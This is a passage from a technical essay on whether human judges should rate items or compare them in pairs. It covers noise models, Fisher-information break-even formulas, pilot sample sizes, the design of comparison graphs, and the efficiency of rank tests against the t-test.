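Even a reliable difference would not settle which format to use, because the test can detect that two distributions differ without showing which is closer to the truth. A difference alone also does not refute the argument for ratings, which allows that a direct comparison could be the same as one derived from ratings, with random slips added. Refuting that argument requires the error rates, which for ages favour direct comparisons by 4 points, though this gap is uncertain.

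### Two experiments from 2026

In the Mechanical Turk experiments, separate groups of people did the rating and the comparing. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked the same 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting to do both. There were five specialists for each of three categories, such as landscapes, and each judged 50 paintings on five qualities, including brush technique and composition. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5, using reference paintings that showed what each score meant. After two days of rest, they compared 612 pairs, with ties allowed.

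Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons of the same 612 pairs. All five experts gave the same answer on 42.4% of direct comparisons and 28.7% of converted ones. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for converted ones. Direct comparisons had the higher kappa in 12 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

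This is better evidence than a comparison between different people, and it comes from experts. But it is evidence only about agreement, because the true quality of a painting isn't known. The experts always rated the paintings before comparing them, and Zhao and colleagues accept that this familiarity may have helped the comparisons. The five-step scale must also have hurt the ratings. One expert gave the lowest or highest score 81% of the time. Even if that expert split those scores evenly between the two ends, about a third of the comparisons derived from the ratings would be ties.

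The comparisons also took far longer, about 108 hours of the experts' time against about 7 for the ratings. Judging one pair was not much slower than judging one painting, but each expert had 612 pairs to judge and only 50 paintings to rate. A ranking built from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Averaging three experts' ratings gave a correlation of 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. The two figures are only roughly comparable because each is measured against the full panel's ranking in its own format. Three experts could finish their ratings in about 1.4 hours between them, while one expert needed about 7 hours for the comparisons. Using fewer pairs would have narrowed this gap in time, perhaps without much loss of accuracy.

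Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, also found that people agreed more and answered faster when comparing than when rating. Eight people answered ten questions in each format about how well captions fitted images. On average, any two of them gave the same answer to 95% of the comparisons, while their ratings had a correlation of 0.65. But the comparisons were easy, since in at least eight of the ten pairs, earlier ratings of the two captions differed by 1.9 points or more on a five-point scale. The experiment therefore adds little evidence about captions with similar ratings.

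### Running a pilot

The advantage of direct comparisons ranges from large to undetectable across these tasks, so the results for circles or paintings are a poor guide to a new project. In their preprint, Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise in both formats on a few items whose answers are known. Such a pilot could go as follows.

1. Choose items with known answers that are about as hard to tell apart as the real ones. Kemmer, Yoo and colleagues, in *Enhancing Collective Estimates by Aggregating Cardinal and Ordinal Inputs*, used images of dots, which people had to rank and to count by estimate. For written answers, an editor can insert mistakes into a good text, so that the original is known to be better.
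2. Assign each worker to a format at random. Give both groups the same number of answers to produce, or pay them in proportion, so that neither has a reason to hurry.
3. Keep the raw ratings. Record wrong orders and ties separately, and divide the time by the number of answers.
4. Calculate the error of the converted comparisons, then estimate the final quantity of interest from the unconverted ratings and from the comparisons. A project that needs the best item should check how often each format finds it, and one that needs sizes should check the error in the sizes.

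"A few" items and workers will reveal only a large gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p and q at the usual 5% level, each format needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

independent answers. Telling 6% from 17%, as with the circles, takes about 130 answers per format. Telling 17% from 20%, as with the distances, takes about 2,600, more than six times as many as Shah and colleagues had. With 400 answers per format, the pilot could reliably tell 17% from 25% but nothing much finer.

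Answers from one worker tend to resemble each other, which raises the required number further. If each worker gives k answers and any two of them have a correlation of r, n has to grow by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. With eight answers per worker and a correlation of only 0.05, the 2,600 answers become about 3,500, or some 440 workers in each format. A pilot this large makes sense for a project that will collect hundreds of thousands of judgements. A project that needs only five thousand would use them all on the pilot. It would do better to run a small pilot and choose a format based on ties, time and whether it needs actual magnitudes.

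## Calculating how much less noisy a comparison must be

Comparisons have to be less noisy than ratings to make up for the distances they leave out. An analyst can calculate how much less noisy they must be by using a model of each format.

In the models that Shah and colleagues use, every item i has a true quality w_i, and people's answers contain independent Gaussian errors. A rating of item i is

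rating = w_i + noise with standard deviation s_c.

A comparison of items i and j follows the Thurstone model:

comparison = sign of (w_i − w_j + noise with standard deviation s_o).

A plus sign means i wins. The c stands for cardinal and the o for ordinal. Item i wins with probability Φ((w_i − w_j)/s_o), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Here s_c is the standard deviation of the error in judging one item, and s_o is the standard deviation of the error in judging the difference between two items. Subtracting one rating from another gives a difference whose error has standard deviation √2 × s_c. Direct comparisons are therefore more accurate than comparisons derived from ratings whenever s_o is less than √2 × s_c, and Shah and colleagues conclude from their error rates that this is typically the case.

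### What remains when only the sign is recorded

Fisher information measures how precisely data can be used to estimate an unknown number. It adds up over independent answers, and with many answers, the smallest variance an estimate can have is roughly one divided by the total. If people could report the noisy difference itself, each report would have variance s_o² and provide information of 1/s_o² about the true gap.

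A comparison reports only the sign. Let x be the true gap divided by s_o, so that the better item wins with probability p = Φ(x). Over N comparisons, the share of wins has variance p(1 − p)/N. To turn that share into an estimate of the gap, the analyst has to divide by the rate at which p changes with the gap, which is φ(x)/s_o, where φ is the normal density. The information per comparison is therefore φ(x)²/[s_o² × p(1 − p)]. Dividing by 1/s_o² gives the fraction that the sign keeps:

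η(x) = φ(x)² / [Φ(x)(1 − Φ(x))].

For two equal items, this is 2/π, or about 64%.

| True gap | Chance that the better item wins | Information kept by the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 1 × s_o | 84% | 44% |
| 2 × s_o | 97.7% | 13% |
| 3 × s_o | 99.9% | 1.5% |

At a gap of three s_o, the worse item wins about once in 740 comparisons, so a hundred comparisons would probably all go the same way, as they would at a gap of five s_o. That result would leave no real doubt about which item is better, but it would provide very little information about the size of the gap. Comparisons are therefore efficient for measuring small gaps but very inefficient for large ones.

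Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, analyse the same loss in a more general setting, where each measurement is reduced to a single yes or no. One of their examples is a business that wants to know its clients' average income but, for privacy, asks each client only a yes/no question. With Gaussian noise, the business needs at least π/2 (about 1.57) times as many clients as it would if they gave their incomes. To get close to this minimum, the business must choose a question that splits the clients about evenly, which requires knowing roughly what the average is. Kipnis and Duchi prove that adjusting the question once is enough. The business can ask a first group, estimate the average from their answers, and use that estimate to choose a better question for everyone else.

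The threshold in a comparison is fixed, because the question is always whether the difference between two items is above zero. But whoever chooses the pairs can choose which items to compare. The most efficient way to measure an item's quality is to compare it with items of about the same quality.

### The break-even formula

Suppose there are d items of nearly equal quality and a budget of n answers. Comparisons provide no information about the average quality of the set, because adding the same amount to every item's quality doesn't change the gaps between them. A fair calculation therefore measures each item's quality relative to the average.

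If people rate the items, each item gets n/d ratings, and their mean has variance s_c² × d/n. Subtracting the average of all the items lowers this slightly, to

error of ratings = s_c² × (d − 1)/n per item.

If people compare the items, and every pair comes up equally often, each of the d(d − 1)/2 pairs gets m = 2n/[d(d − 1)] comparisons. Since the sign keeps 2/π of the information, the estimate of one gap has variance (π/2) × s_o²/m. An item's quality relative to the average is the sum of its gaps to the other d − 1 items, divided by d. Its variance is (d − 1)/d² times the variance of one gap, so

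error of comparisons = (π/4) × s_o² × (d − 1)²/(d × n) per item.

Dividing the second error by the first gives

error of comparisons / error of ratings = (1 − 1/d) × (π/4) × (s_o²/s_c²).

The ratio doesn't depend on the number of answers, and it barely depends on the number of items once there are more than a few. Comparisons are better when the ratio is below 1.

The formula assumes that a comparison takes as much effort as a rating, but a person has to look at two items to make a comparison and only one to give a rating. If we instead fix the total number of items looked at, we get half as many comparisons as ratings, and the ratio doubles. The table shows the result for ten items and s_c = 1.

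| Noise in comparisons, s_o | Ratio at equal numbers of answers | Ratio at equal numbers of items looked at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

With s_o = 0.8, comparisons have less error both per answer and per item looked at. With s_o = 1, they have 29% less error per answer but 41% more per item looked at, so the choice depends on whether we count answers or items looked at. For ten items, the break-even values of s_o are 1.19 × s_c per answer and 0.84 × s_c per item looked at. For a very large set, they fall to 1.13 × s_c and 0.80 × s_c.

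The last row shows where direct and converted comparisons are equally accurate. Between 1.19 and 1.41, direct comparisons are more accurate than converted ones, but ratings still give better estimates per answer. In that range, a lower error rate alone is not a good reason to choose comparisons.

If a comparison takes c times as much time or money as a rating, the ratio at equal numbers of answers must be multiplied by c. The Mechanical Turk workers took about as long to compare two items as to rate one, so c was close to 1 for time. For long essays, where reading takes most of the time, c would be closer to 2. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, ran simulations with the times and noise levels found in studies of image quality. On average, comparisons gave better estimates for the same amount of time, but the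 relative noise varied between tasks and datasets, and they too recommend a pilot.

### Checking the formula against the data-processing inequality

If a comparison were a processed pair of ratings, the formula should show that ratings never do worse. Suppose a person compares two items by forming a fresh inner rating of each, with the usual noise s_c, and subtracting one from the other. Then s_o² = 2s_c². Each comparison uses two inner ratings, so a fair test compares the methods at equal numbers of items looked at. The ratio is then π × (1 − 1/d), which is 1.57 for two items and 2.83 for ten. It is above 1 for any number of items from two up, so ratings always do better, as the data-processing inequality requires.

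With two items, the whole loss comes from keeping only the sign. With ten, the loss is 1.8 times as large, because an analyst can compare a written rating with those of all nine other items, while an inner rating is used in only one comparison and then lost.

The ratio for two items is 0.79 when the numbers of answers are equal, which seems to favour comparisons. This does not contradict the data-processing inequality, because a hundred comparisons would use two hundred inner ratings but are being measured against only a hundred written ratings.

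Comparisons can win per item looked at only if something makes them less noisy than the difference between two ratings. One possibility is that people lose accuracy when they turn an impression into a number. Suppose the impression has noise v and writing down a number adds independent noise r, so that s_c² = v² + r² and s_o² = 2v². With ten items, comparisons win per answer if r is more than 0.64 × v, but they win per item looked at only if r is more than 1.35 × v, which means that writing down the number adds more noise than the impression already contained.

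A comparison can also be less noisy because errors cancel. As Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues explain, Thurstone's original model allows the errors in the two impressions to have a correlation ρ. If both have standard deviation s_c, then s_o² = 2s_c²(1 − ρ). For example, someone who views two photographs on the same dim screen may underrate both without affecting the comparison. With ten items and otherwise independent ratings, comparisons do better per answer if ρ is above 0.29, and per item looked at if it is above 0.65. But if one person rates both photographs on that screen, subtracting the ratings also cancels the shared error, so cancellation favours comparisons only when ratings cannot reproduce it.

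### Getting the noise levels from error rates

Nobody observes s_o or s_c directly, but a pilot with known answers gives error rates, and these can be converted. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, do this for a model in which the items' qualities follow a Gaussian distribution. If the standard deviation of quality is q, their formula implies that a comparison of two randomly chosen items is wrong with probability

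e = (1/π) × arctan(s_o/(√2 × q)).

For a converted comparison, √2 × s_c takes the place of s_o. Combining the two equations removes q:

s_o/s_c = √2 × tan(π × direct error)/tan(π × converted error).

For the piano notes, with errors of 20% and 29%, this gives 0.80. It gives 0.46 for the circles and 1.15 for the distances between cities. Given the break-even values, comparisons should do much better than ratings for circles and slightly better for piano notes, both per answer and per item looked at. For distances, they should do about as well as ratings per answer and worse per item looked at.

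However, the break-even values assume nearly equal items, and these items were not. By the same equations, the standard deviation of the gaps between piano notes is about 1.4 × s_o. Averaged over such gaps, the sign keeps 41% of the information instead of 64%, which raises the ratio per item looked at from 0.90 to at least 1.4. For the circles, the standard deviation is more than 5 × s_o, so most of the comparisons were easy. This explains the low error rate, but easy comparisons carry little information about how much larger one circle is than another.

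The piano notes also provide a rough test of the calculation. Shah and colleagues estimated the frequencies from five people in each format, and both groups judged the same number of notes. By the calculation, ratings should have been more accurate, but comparisons had 13% less squared error. One likely reason is that 25 comparisons of ten notes are too few for a formula that assumes many answers. Another is that each converted comparison used two ratings from one person. If somebody guesses every frequency too high, the error cancels within that person's comparisons but remains when an analyst averages ratings across people. The calculated s_c is then too low. The formula is useful for ruling out a clearly worse format, but not for choosing between formats with similar accuracy.

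### What the minimax theorem establishes

Shah and colleagues also proved a more general result about the minimax error, which does not require nearly equal items. The minimax error is the expected squared error of the best possible method when the true qualities are least favourable. They assume that all qualities lie between −B and B and average zero, that people compare every pair equally often, and that n is large.

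For ratings, the minimax error per item is exactly s_c² × d/n. For comparisons, the 2014 preprint by Shah and colleagues gives a lower and an upper bound:

0.0008κ × s_o² × d/n ≤ error per item ≤ (5/κ²) × s_o² × d/n,

where κ = Φ(2B/s_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/s_o)). The journal version gives s_c² × d/n as the total error over all items, which leaves out a factor of d. Each item gets n/d ratings, so s_c² × d/n is the error for one item. Both formats have the same slip there, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

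Both errors halve when the number of answers doubles, and both double when the number of items doubles. If comparisons are the better choice for a small project, growth alone does not change that. The choice depends only on the two noise levels and the range of quality, so a small pilot can inform a large project. This was not obvious in advance, since a rating can take any value and a comparison only two.

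However, the theorem's constants are far too loose to locate the break-even point. If B and s_o are both 1, κ is about 0.022, and the bounds are about 0.00002 d/n and 10,000 d/n, more than eight orders of magnitude apart. The theorem then guarantees that comparisons are better if s_c is above 100 and that ratings are better if it is below 0.004, but any realistic project would fall between those values.

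The Fisher information calculation gives a far narrower result. With many answers and many nearly equal items, the error of comparisons is about 0.79 × s_o² × d/n. If half the items are at −1 and half at 1, with s_o = 1, the error is about 1.3 × d/n. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose, especially when noise is low relative to the range, and leave the exact boundary to future work.

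The limit on the range is essential to the theorem. Shah and colleagues prove that without it the worst-case error of comparisons is infinite. If one item always beats another, the data fit any sufficiently large gap equally well. The worst-case error of ratings stays finite in this model even without the limit.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

So far, we have assumed that every pair is compared equally often. But a hundred items make 4,950 pairs, and most projects compare only some of them. To see how leaving out pairs affects the results, we can draw a dot for each item and a line between any two items that somebody compares. Shah and colleagues call this the comparison graph. It has to be connected, because if nobody compares any item in one group with any item in another, we cannot place the two groups on a common scale.

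A complete graph has a line between every pair of items. In a path, people compare the first item with the second, the second with the third, and so on. The gap between the first and last items is the sum of all the gaps between neighbours, so the errors in those gaps add up too. With d nearly equal items and the same number of comparisons, the average error per item is (d + 1)/3 times as large for a path as for a complete graph, which is 3.7 times for ten items and 34 times for a hundred. In a star, where people compare every item with one central item, the error is just under twice that of a complete graph, however many items there are.

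Shah and colleagues obtain the same pattern without assuming near-equality. The error per item grows in proportion to d/n for a complete graph or a star, but at least as fast as d²/n for a path. They tested five graphs on Mechanical Turk, with 140 workers for each of three tasks. The complete graph generally gave the lowest error and the path the highest. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) gives an electrical analogy for the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the Gaussian curve with a logistic one. If every line in the graph is a resistor, the relative error grows with the square root of the graph's total resistance. A path has high resistance because current can take only one route between its ends.

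This limits the advice to compare items of similar quality. Followed strictly, that advice produces a path through the sorted items, in which each comparison is informative about the gap between its two items but errors accumulate from one end to the other. A better plan is an expander, a graph in which each item is compared with only a few others but no large group of items is nearly cut off from the rest. Its error grows at the same rate as a complete graph's, but it needs far fewer distinct pairs, which is why Shah and colleagues recommend expanders for small samples.

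The best pairs to compare also depend on the purpose. Goldberger and Rudi consider someone picking the best few items from a large pool, such as job applicants. A comparison between the two weakest applicants may be very reliable but is useless for this decision. They propose starting mostly with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which quickly separate strong applicants from weak ones, and then gradually moving to comparisons among those near the cut-off. At each step, their method chooses the question that most reduces the expected loss from picking the wrong applicants, per unit of cost. An early version unfairly favoured ratings because it gave them credit for revealing the pool's average quality, which doesn't affect who belongs in the top few.

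*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) likewise found in simulations that mixing the two formats can beat using either alone on the same budget. The advantage appeared when accuracy about the top items mattered most and the method directed comparisons towards them. When comparisons are spread evenly and every item matters equally, choosing one format remains reasonable.

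### If the noise model is wrong

The 64% figure assumes Gaussian noise, but Kipnis and Duchi's formula also covers other noise distributions. For two equal items, the sign keeps 75% of the Fisher information if the noise is logistic, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and 100% if it follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. The Gaussian calculation is therefore relatively unfavorable to comparisons when gaps are small. According to Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models give similar results in practice, so the choice between those two matters little.

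Occasional carelessness matters more, because estimates of large gaps depend on the worse item's rare wins. Suppose one item is better than another by 3 × s_o, and workers press the wrong button 2% of the time. The worse item wins 2.1% of comparisons instead of 0.1%, and an analyst who trusts the Thurstone model will estimate the gap at only 2 × s_o. The same carelessness would barely change the estimate of a gap of 0.5 × s_o.

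The rating model is probably further from reality, since it assumes that people can write down any number. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records only whether an item seems better than some threshold. Even for items close to the threshold, such a rating loses 36% of the information, as does a comparison of equal items. This loss raises the break-even value of s_o for ten items from 1.19 × s_c to 1.49 × s_c per answer, and from 0.84 × s_c to 1.05 × s_c per item looked at.

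Low noise can even be a disadvantage on a coarse scale. If two items deserve 7.1 and 7.3, and everyone rounds perfectly to the nearest whole number, both items always get a 7, and more ratings will never separate them. Yet s_c would be zero, so these ratings would count as flawless in the formula. A little noise before rounding would help, because the better item would then get an 8 slightly more often. Differences between raters can also help, since a rater whose cut-off falls between the two items will rate them differently. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) analyses how hard it is to find such raters and concludes that a fine-grained ranking takes far fewer comparisons than discrete ratings, even when nobody makes any errors.

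## When converting ratings to rankings loses nothing useful

Once the judges have finished rating and nobody will look at the items again, the data-processing inequality applies, so converting the ratings into a ranking can't add information about quality. This differs from designing a form, when the judges have yet to rate the items.

Yet analysts sometimes get better results after discarding the distances between ratings. This can happen if the distances are unrelated to the quantity of interest, or if the analyst's method handles them badly. More often, conversion loses useful information, and the analyst needs to know how much.

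### When the order is sufficient

Conversion loses nothing when the order is a sufficient statistic for W. To check this in a given model, take any two hypotheses about quality, w and w′, and work out how much more probable the ratings are under one than under the other:

P(R | w) / P(R | w′).

If this likelihood ratio is the same for all sets of ratings that have the same order, the order is sufficient. Data change a Bayesian's beliefs only through this ratio, so a Bayesian would reach the same beliefs from the ranking as from the ratings.

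Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, describe a model in which this happens. They study graded comparisons, in which a judge says which of two items is better and by how much. (They call these "ordinal" and plain comparisons "binary".) Subtracting one person's rating of item B from the same person's rating of item A also gives a graded comparison. An answer k runs from −K to K, leaving out zero. Its sign shows which item won, and its size shows by how much. If the true quality gap is γ, the probability of answer k is

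P(k) = exp[g(sign(k) × γ) + h(k)] / Z(γ).

Here g is an increasing function with g(−x) = −g(x), h sets how common each strength is and has the same value for k and −k, and Z(γ) makes the probabilities add up to one. To compare two possible gaps, γ and γ′, divide one probability by the other:

P(k | γ) / P(k | γ′) = exp[g(sign(k) × γ) − g(sign(k) × γ′)] × Z(γ′)/Z(γ).

The term h(k) cancels, so only the sign of k remains, and "far better" is exactly as much evidence as "slightly better". It is as if the judge picked a winner with a probability that depends on the gap, then chose the strength at random, independently of the items.

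Under other models, converting ratings to rankings does lose useful information. Suppose a graded answer k is the true gap plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, and the question is whether A is better by γ or worse by γ. The likelihood ratio is then exp(2γk/s²), which grows with k, so a large k is strong evidence that A is better. Adding up the answers is the right way to combine them.

The two models also predict different winning margins. In the model of Xu, Zhang and Wang, an item wins by the same average margin whether it is the better or the worse of the two. In the Gaussian model with a gap of one standard deviation, the average winning margin is 1.29 standard deviations for the better item and 0.53 for the worse one. An analyst can therefore take pairs in which one item wins clearly more often and check whether that item also wins by a larger average margin.

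An order that is not sufficient for quality can still be enough for a particular decision. If one judge has rated two answers and a company must send one of them, the company should usually send the higher-rated one, however wide the gap. The gap matters when the company has a third option, such as the expert who charged 25 cents, or has another judge's ratings to combine with the first judge's.

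### When the method adds noise

Xu, Zhang and Wang also show that discarding the strengths can improve a ranking. They use a counting method that adds up the answers for a pair, A and B, and puts A first if the total is positive. The total is the sum of the strengths for graded answers and A's wins minus its losses after conversion.

Take g(x) = x and a gap of 0.1, so that the better item wins 55% of comparisons. Suppose there are four strengths, from 1 to 4, which occur 61%, 25%, 10% and 4% of the time. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the strengths, which is their squared mean divided by their variance, is then 3.57. With L comparisons and L large, the chance of putting the two items in the wrong order is about

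Φ(−√L × sinh γ) when counting wins, and

Φ(−√L × tanh γ / √(1/SNR + 1 − tanh² γ)) when adding up strengths.

For 500 comparisons, these are Φ(−2.24) and Φ(−1.98), so counting wins gives the wrong order 1.3% of the time and adding up strengths does so 2.4% of the time.

Adding up strengths reduces accuracy because one "far better" cancels four answers of "slightly better", although every answer is equally good evidence. For small gaps, adding up strengths takes 1 + 1/SNR times as many comparisons as ignoring them to reach the same accuracy, or 1.28 times here. More grades can make this worse. Xu, Zhang and Wang derive the lowest possible SNR when stronger answers are never more common than weaker ones. For ten grades it is 0.73, so adding up strengths could take up to 2.4 times as many comparisons.

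None of this violates the data-processing inequality, which concerns only the best use of each signal. In this model, the best use of the graded answers is to ignore the strengths.

In one of Xu, Zhang and Wang's simulations with two items, counting wins does better than using the strengths only after a certain number of comparisons. This is because they treat a tied count as a failure, and 50 comparisons between items with a gap of 0.05 end 25–25 about one time in ten. If a coin toss settles the ties, no rule can beat counting wins at any sample size, because under the model only the winners matter.

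### Whether strength is noise in real data

Xu, Zhang and Wang base their model partly on three datasets in which large differences are rarer than small ones: winning margins in professional basketball, film ratings from the MovieLens website, and GPT-4's ratings of answers by language models. Large differences are also rare under the Gaussian model when the true gaps are modest, so this pattern doesn't show that strength is unrelated to the true gap.

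They then tested the two counting methods on MovieLens, where users give films one to five stars. They kept films with at least 200 ratings. For each pair of films, they calculated the difference between the two ratings given by each user who had rated both, leaving out ties. They used 70% of these differences to decide which film was better, either by adding them up or by counting wins, and checked how often the result matched the preferences in the other 30%. They repeated this with 100 random splits. Counting wins predicted the held-out preferences more accurately.

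The test favours counting wins, however, because it scores predictions by who wins. Suppose six users in ten prefer film A by one star and four prefer film B by three stars. Film A leads by six wins to four, while film B leads by twelve stars to six. Counting wins correctly identifies the film that more users prefer, and adding up the stars correctly identifies the film with the higher total rating. The test scores only the first, so adding up the stars would do worse on this pair even with unlimited data.

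The advantage may also be very small. Xu, Zhang and Wang report a t-statistic of 18.6 and a p-value of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷⁷. Judging by these two figures together, the test appears to have treated hundreds of thousands of accuracy scores as independent, although many came from overlapping splits of the same ratings. With that many scores, an average advantage of a few hundredths of a standard deviation would produce such a result.

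So the MovieLens result supports counting wins when the aim is to predict which of two films another user will prefer, but it is weak evidence that the number of stars is noise.

### How much ranks lose in a standard test

Statisticians have studied a related conversion since the 1940s. Suppose fifty people rate one essay and another fifty rate a second essay. The t-test compares the two average ratings relative to the spread of the ratings. The Wilcoxon test replaces all hundred ratings with their ranks, from 1 to 100, and adds up the ranks for one essay.

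The efficiency of the Wilcoxon test relative to the t-test is the ratio of the sample sizes at which they detect a small difference equally often. An efficiency of 95% means that the Wilcoxon test needs 100 ratings to do what the t-test does with 95. The exact figure is a limit for large samples and small differences. Van Zwet (2012), in *Erich Lehmann on rank methods*, gives a formula due to Pitman:

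efficiency = 12σ² × (∫ f(x)² dx)²,

where f is the density of the ratings and σ is their standard deviation. It assumes that the two sets of ratings have the same distribution except for a shift. The formula gives the following results for some common distributions.

| Distribution of the ratings | Efficiency of the Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|
| Parabolic hump (the worst case) | 86.4% |
| Normal | 95.5% |
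| Uniform | 100% |
| Logistic | 110% |
| Laplace | 150% |
| Exponential | 300% |

For the normal distribution, the efficiency is 3/π, which Mood (1954) also calculated in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests*. The efficiency never falls below 86.4%, as Hodges and Lehmann (1956) proved in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, and it has no upper limit.

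Values above 100% occur because the t-test relies on averages, which a few extreme values can distort, and so makes poor use of heavy-tailed data. They do not mean that ranks contain more information than ratings, since a test designed for the true distribution would do at least as well as the Wilcoxon test.

Even the small loss under normality is avoidable. Chernoff and Savage (1958), in *Asymptotic Normality and Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Test Statistics*, studied a test that replaces each rank with the value expected at that rank in a normal sample. They proved that it is at least as efficient as the t-test for detecting a shift, whatever the distribution.

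The results also extend beyond testing. To estimate the size of the shift, an analyst can subtract each rating of the second essay from each rating of the first and take the median of the differences. Hodges and Lehmann (1963) proved in *Estimates of Location Based on Rank Tests* that such estimates have the same relative efficiency as the tests they come from. This estimate uses the ratings themselves, though, since ranks alone cannot show how many points apart two essays are. According to van Zwet, the same efficiencies apply to choosing the best of several groups by their ranks.

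### What these efficiencies mean for ratings

Someone who has only each judge's published ranking cannot run the Wilcoxon test on the essays. The test combines all the judges' ratings into one list, so it compares one judge's 8 with another judge's 7. Keeping only the order within each judge's ratings discards those comparisons, and the loss can be much larger.

Hodges and Lehmann (1962), in *Rank Methods for Combination of Independent Experiments in Analysis of Variance*, give the efficiency of ranking each judge's scores separately. If each judge scores k items and the noise is normal, the efficiency is (3/π) × k/(k + 1).

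| Items per judge | Efficiency of separate rankings |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 15 | 90% |
| Very many | 95% |

With two items, the efficiency is 2/π, or about 64%, the same fraction of the information that a single comparison of nearly equal items keeps. Hodges and Lehmann call the efficiency for small groups "unpleasantly low". They propose subtracting each judge's average from that judge's scores and then ranking all the adjusted scores together. Van Zwet notes that this raises the efficiency from 64% to 95% with two items per judge. The subtraction also removes any constant difference between harsh and generous judges, but not differences in how widely they spread their scores.

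Real ratings also have ties and a limited range. The limited range rules out extreme values, so the large gains for heavy tails are more relevant to open-ended numbers, such as guesses of the distance between two cities. De Winter and Dodou (2010), in *Five-Point Likert Items*, compared the two tests on simulated five-point answers. They invented fourteen distributions, some skewed or with two peaks, and drew 10,000 pairs of samples for each combination of two distributions. For most combinations, the tests detected differences about equally often.

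Some exceptions favored the Wilcoxon test and others the t-test. In one case, with 200 answers per group, the t-test missed the difference 71% of the time and the Wilcoxon test only 9%. The averages of the two distributions were close, at 3.70 and 3.54, but a random answer from the first was higher than one from the second 59% of the time, counting ties as half. The t-test did better when one group had 45% of its answers at each end of the scale, by up to 26 percentage points with 30 answers per group.

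The t-test checks for a difference in averages, while the Wilcoxon test checks whether one group's answers tend to be higher than the other's, so neither is simply more accurate in such cases. The same ambiguity arose with the two films. An analyst who needs the average has to keep the ratings, however efficient the ranks are.

### Usable information

Mutual information measures what an ideal observer could learn from a signal. An actual analyst has a particular method, and conversion can help that method even though it adds no information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this idea exact. Let V be the set of prediction rules that somebody is able to use. Each rule f takes a signal X and gives a probability for every possible value of the target W. The uncertainty that remains with the best available rule is

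H_V(W|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(W|X) over all f in V.

(Strictly, this is an infimum, since there may be no single best rule.) The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with having no signal:

I_V(X → W) = H_V(W) − H_V(W|X).

Usable information is never negative if V includes the option of ignoring the signal. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information, and processing can't increase it. Processing can increase usable information when V is smaller. Xu, Zhao and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains as much information as the plain text because unlimited computation could recover one from the other. But a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from the message until somebody decrypts it.

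For a case with ratings, return to the model in which the strength of a graded comparison is noise. Suppose each answer names the better item 80% of the time, and strengths from 1 to 4 are as common as before. Let V contain the logistic rules

P(A is better) = 1/(1 + exp(−b × k)),

where the analyst may choose any b. These rules treat "far better" as four times as much evidence, on the log-odds scale, as "slightly better". The best choice of b is about 0.77.

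| Signal and method | Usable information |
|---|---|
| Graded answer, one weight b for all strengths | 0.23 bits |
| Sign of the answer, one weight b | 0.28 bits |
| Graded answer, a separate weight for each strength | 0.28 bits |

The mutual information is 0.28 bits in all three rows. Converting the answers helps the first method because it removes differences in strength that the method would otherwise wrongly treat as informative. Giving the method a separate weight for each strength works just as well, because it can then learn equal weights.

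However, learning the weights takes data. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) analyses this problem for a classifier that sorts cases into two groups. Each case is a list of d numbers with Gaussian noise. The classifier averages the training cases in each group and assigns a new case to the group with the nearer average. With unlimited training data, it becomes the best possible classifier, so no processing can improve it.

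They prove that, for any finite and equal number of training cases per group, some processing lowers the error given by a formula that is accurate for long lists. Their processing shortens the list without reducing the distance between the groups, so it removes only noise. For example, if the group centres are four standard deviations apart and there are 50 training cases per group, shortening the list from 1,000 numbers to 100 cuts the error given by their formula from 14.4% to 3.8%. The best possible error is 2.3%. Converting ratings to rankings might bring a similar benefit if the distances between ratings are mostly noise and there is too little data to learn how to weight them. But the proof requires the processing to keep everything that separates the groups, and a ranking isn't guaranteed to do that.

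### A test on held-out data

Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove that an estimate of usable information from a sample comes close to the true value if the sample is large enough relative to the complexity of the rules in V. An analyst can therefore test whether the distances between ratings are useful for a particular purpose.

The obvious test is to predict the target once from the order and once from the raw ratings, and see which works better. This can mislead, since a method may do badly with raw ratings that contain useful distances. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, faced the same difficulty when studying what the inner layers of language models reveal about grammar. They wanted to know what a layer adds to a simple baseline, so they compared the baseline alone with the baseline and the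 layer together. For ratings, the baseline is the order, and the quantity to estimate is

H_V(W | order) − H_V(W | order and distances).

The test could go as follows.

1. Choose a target that reflects the real purpose, such as which product customers later bought or which essay contained fewer planted mistakes. If the target is the order of some more ratings, the test will favour methods that count wins, as it did with MovieLens.
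2. Set aside part of the data for the final check. Keep all of one judge's ratings on the same side of the split if the aim is to predict for new judges, and all the ratings of one item on the same side if it is to predict for new items.
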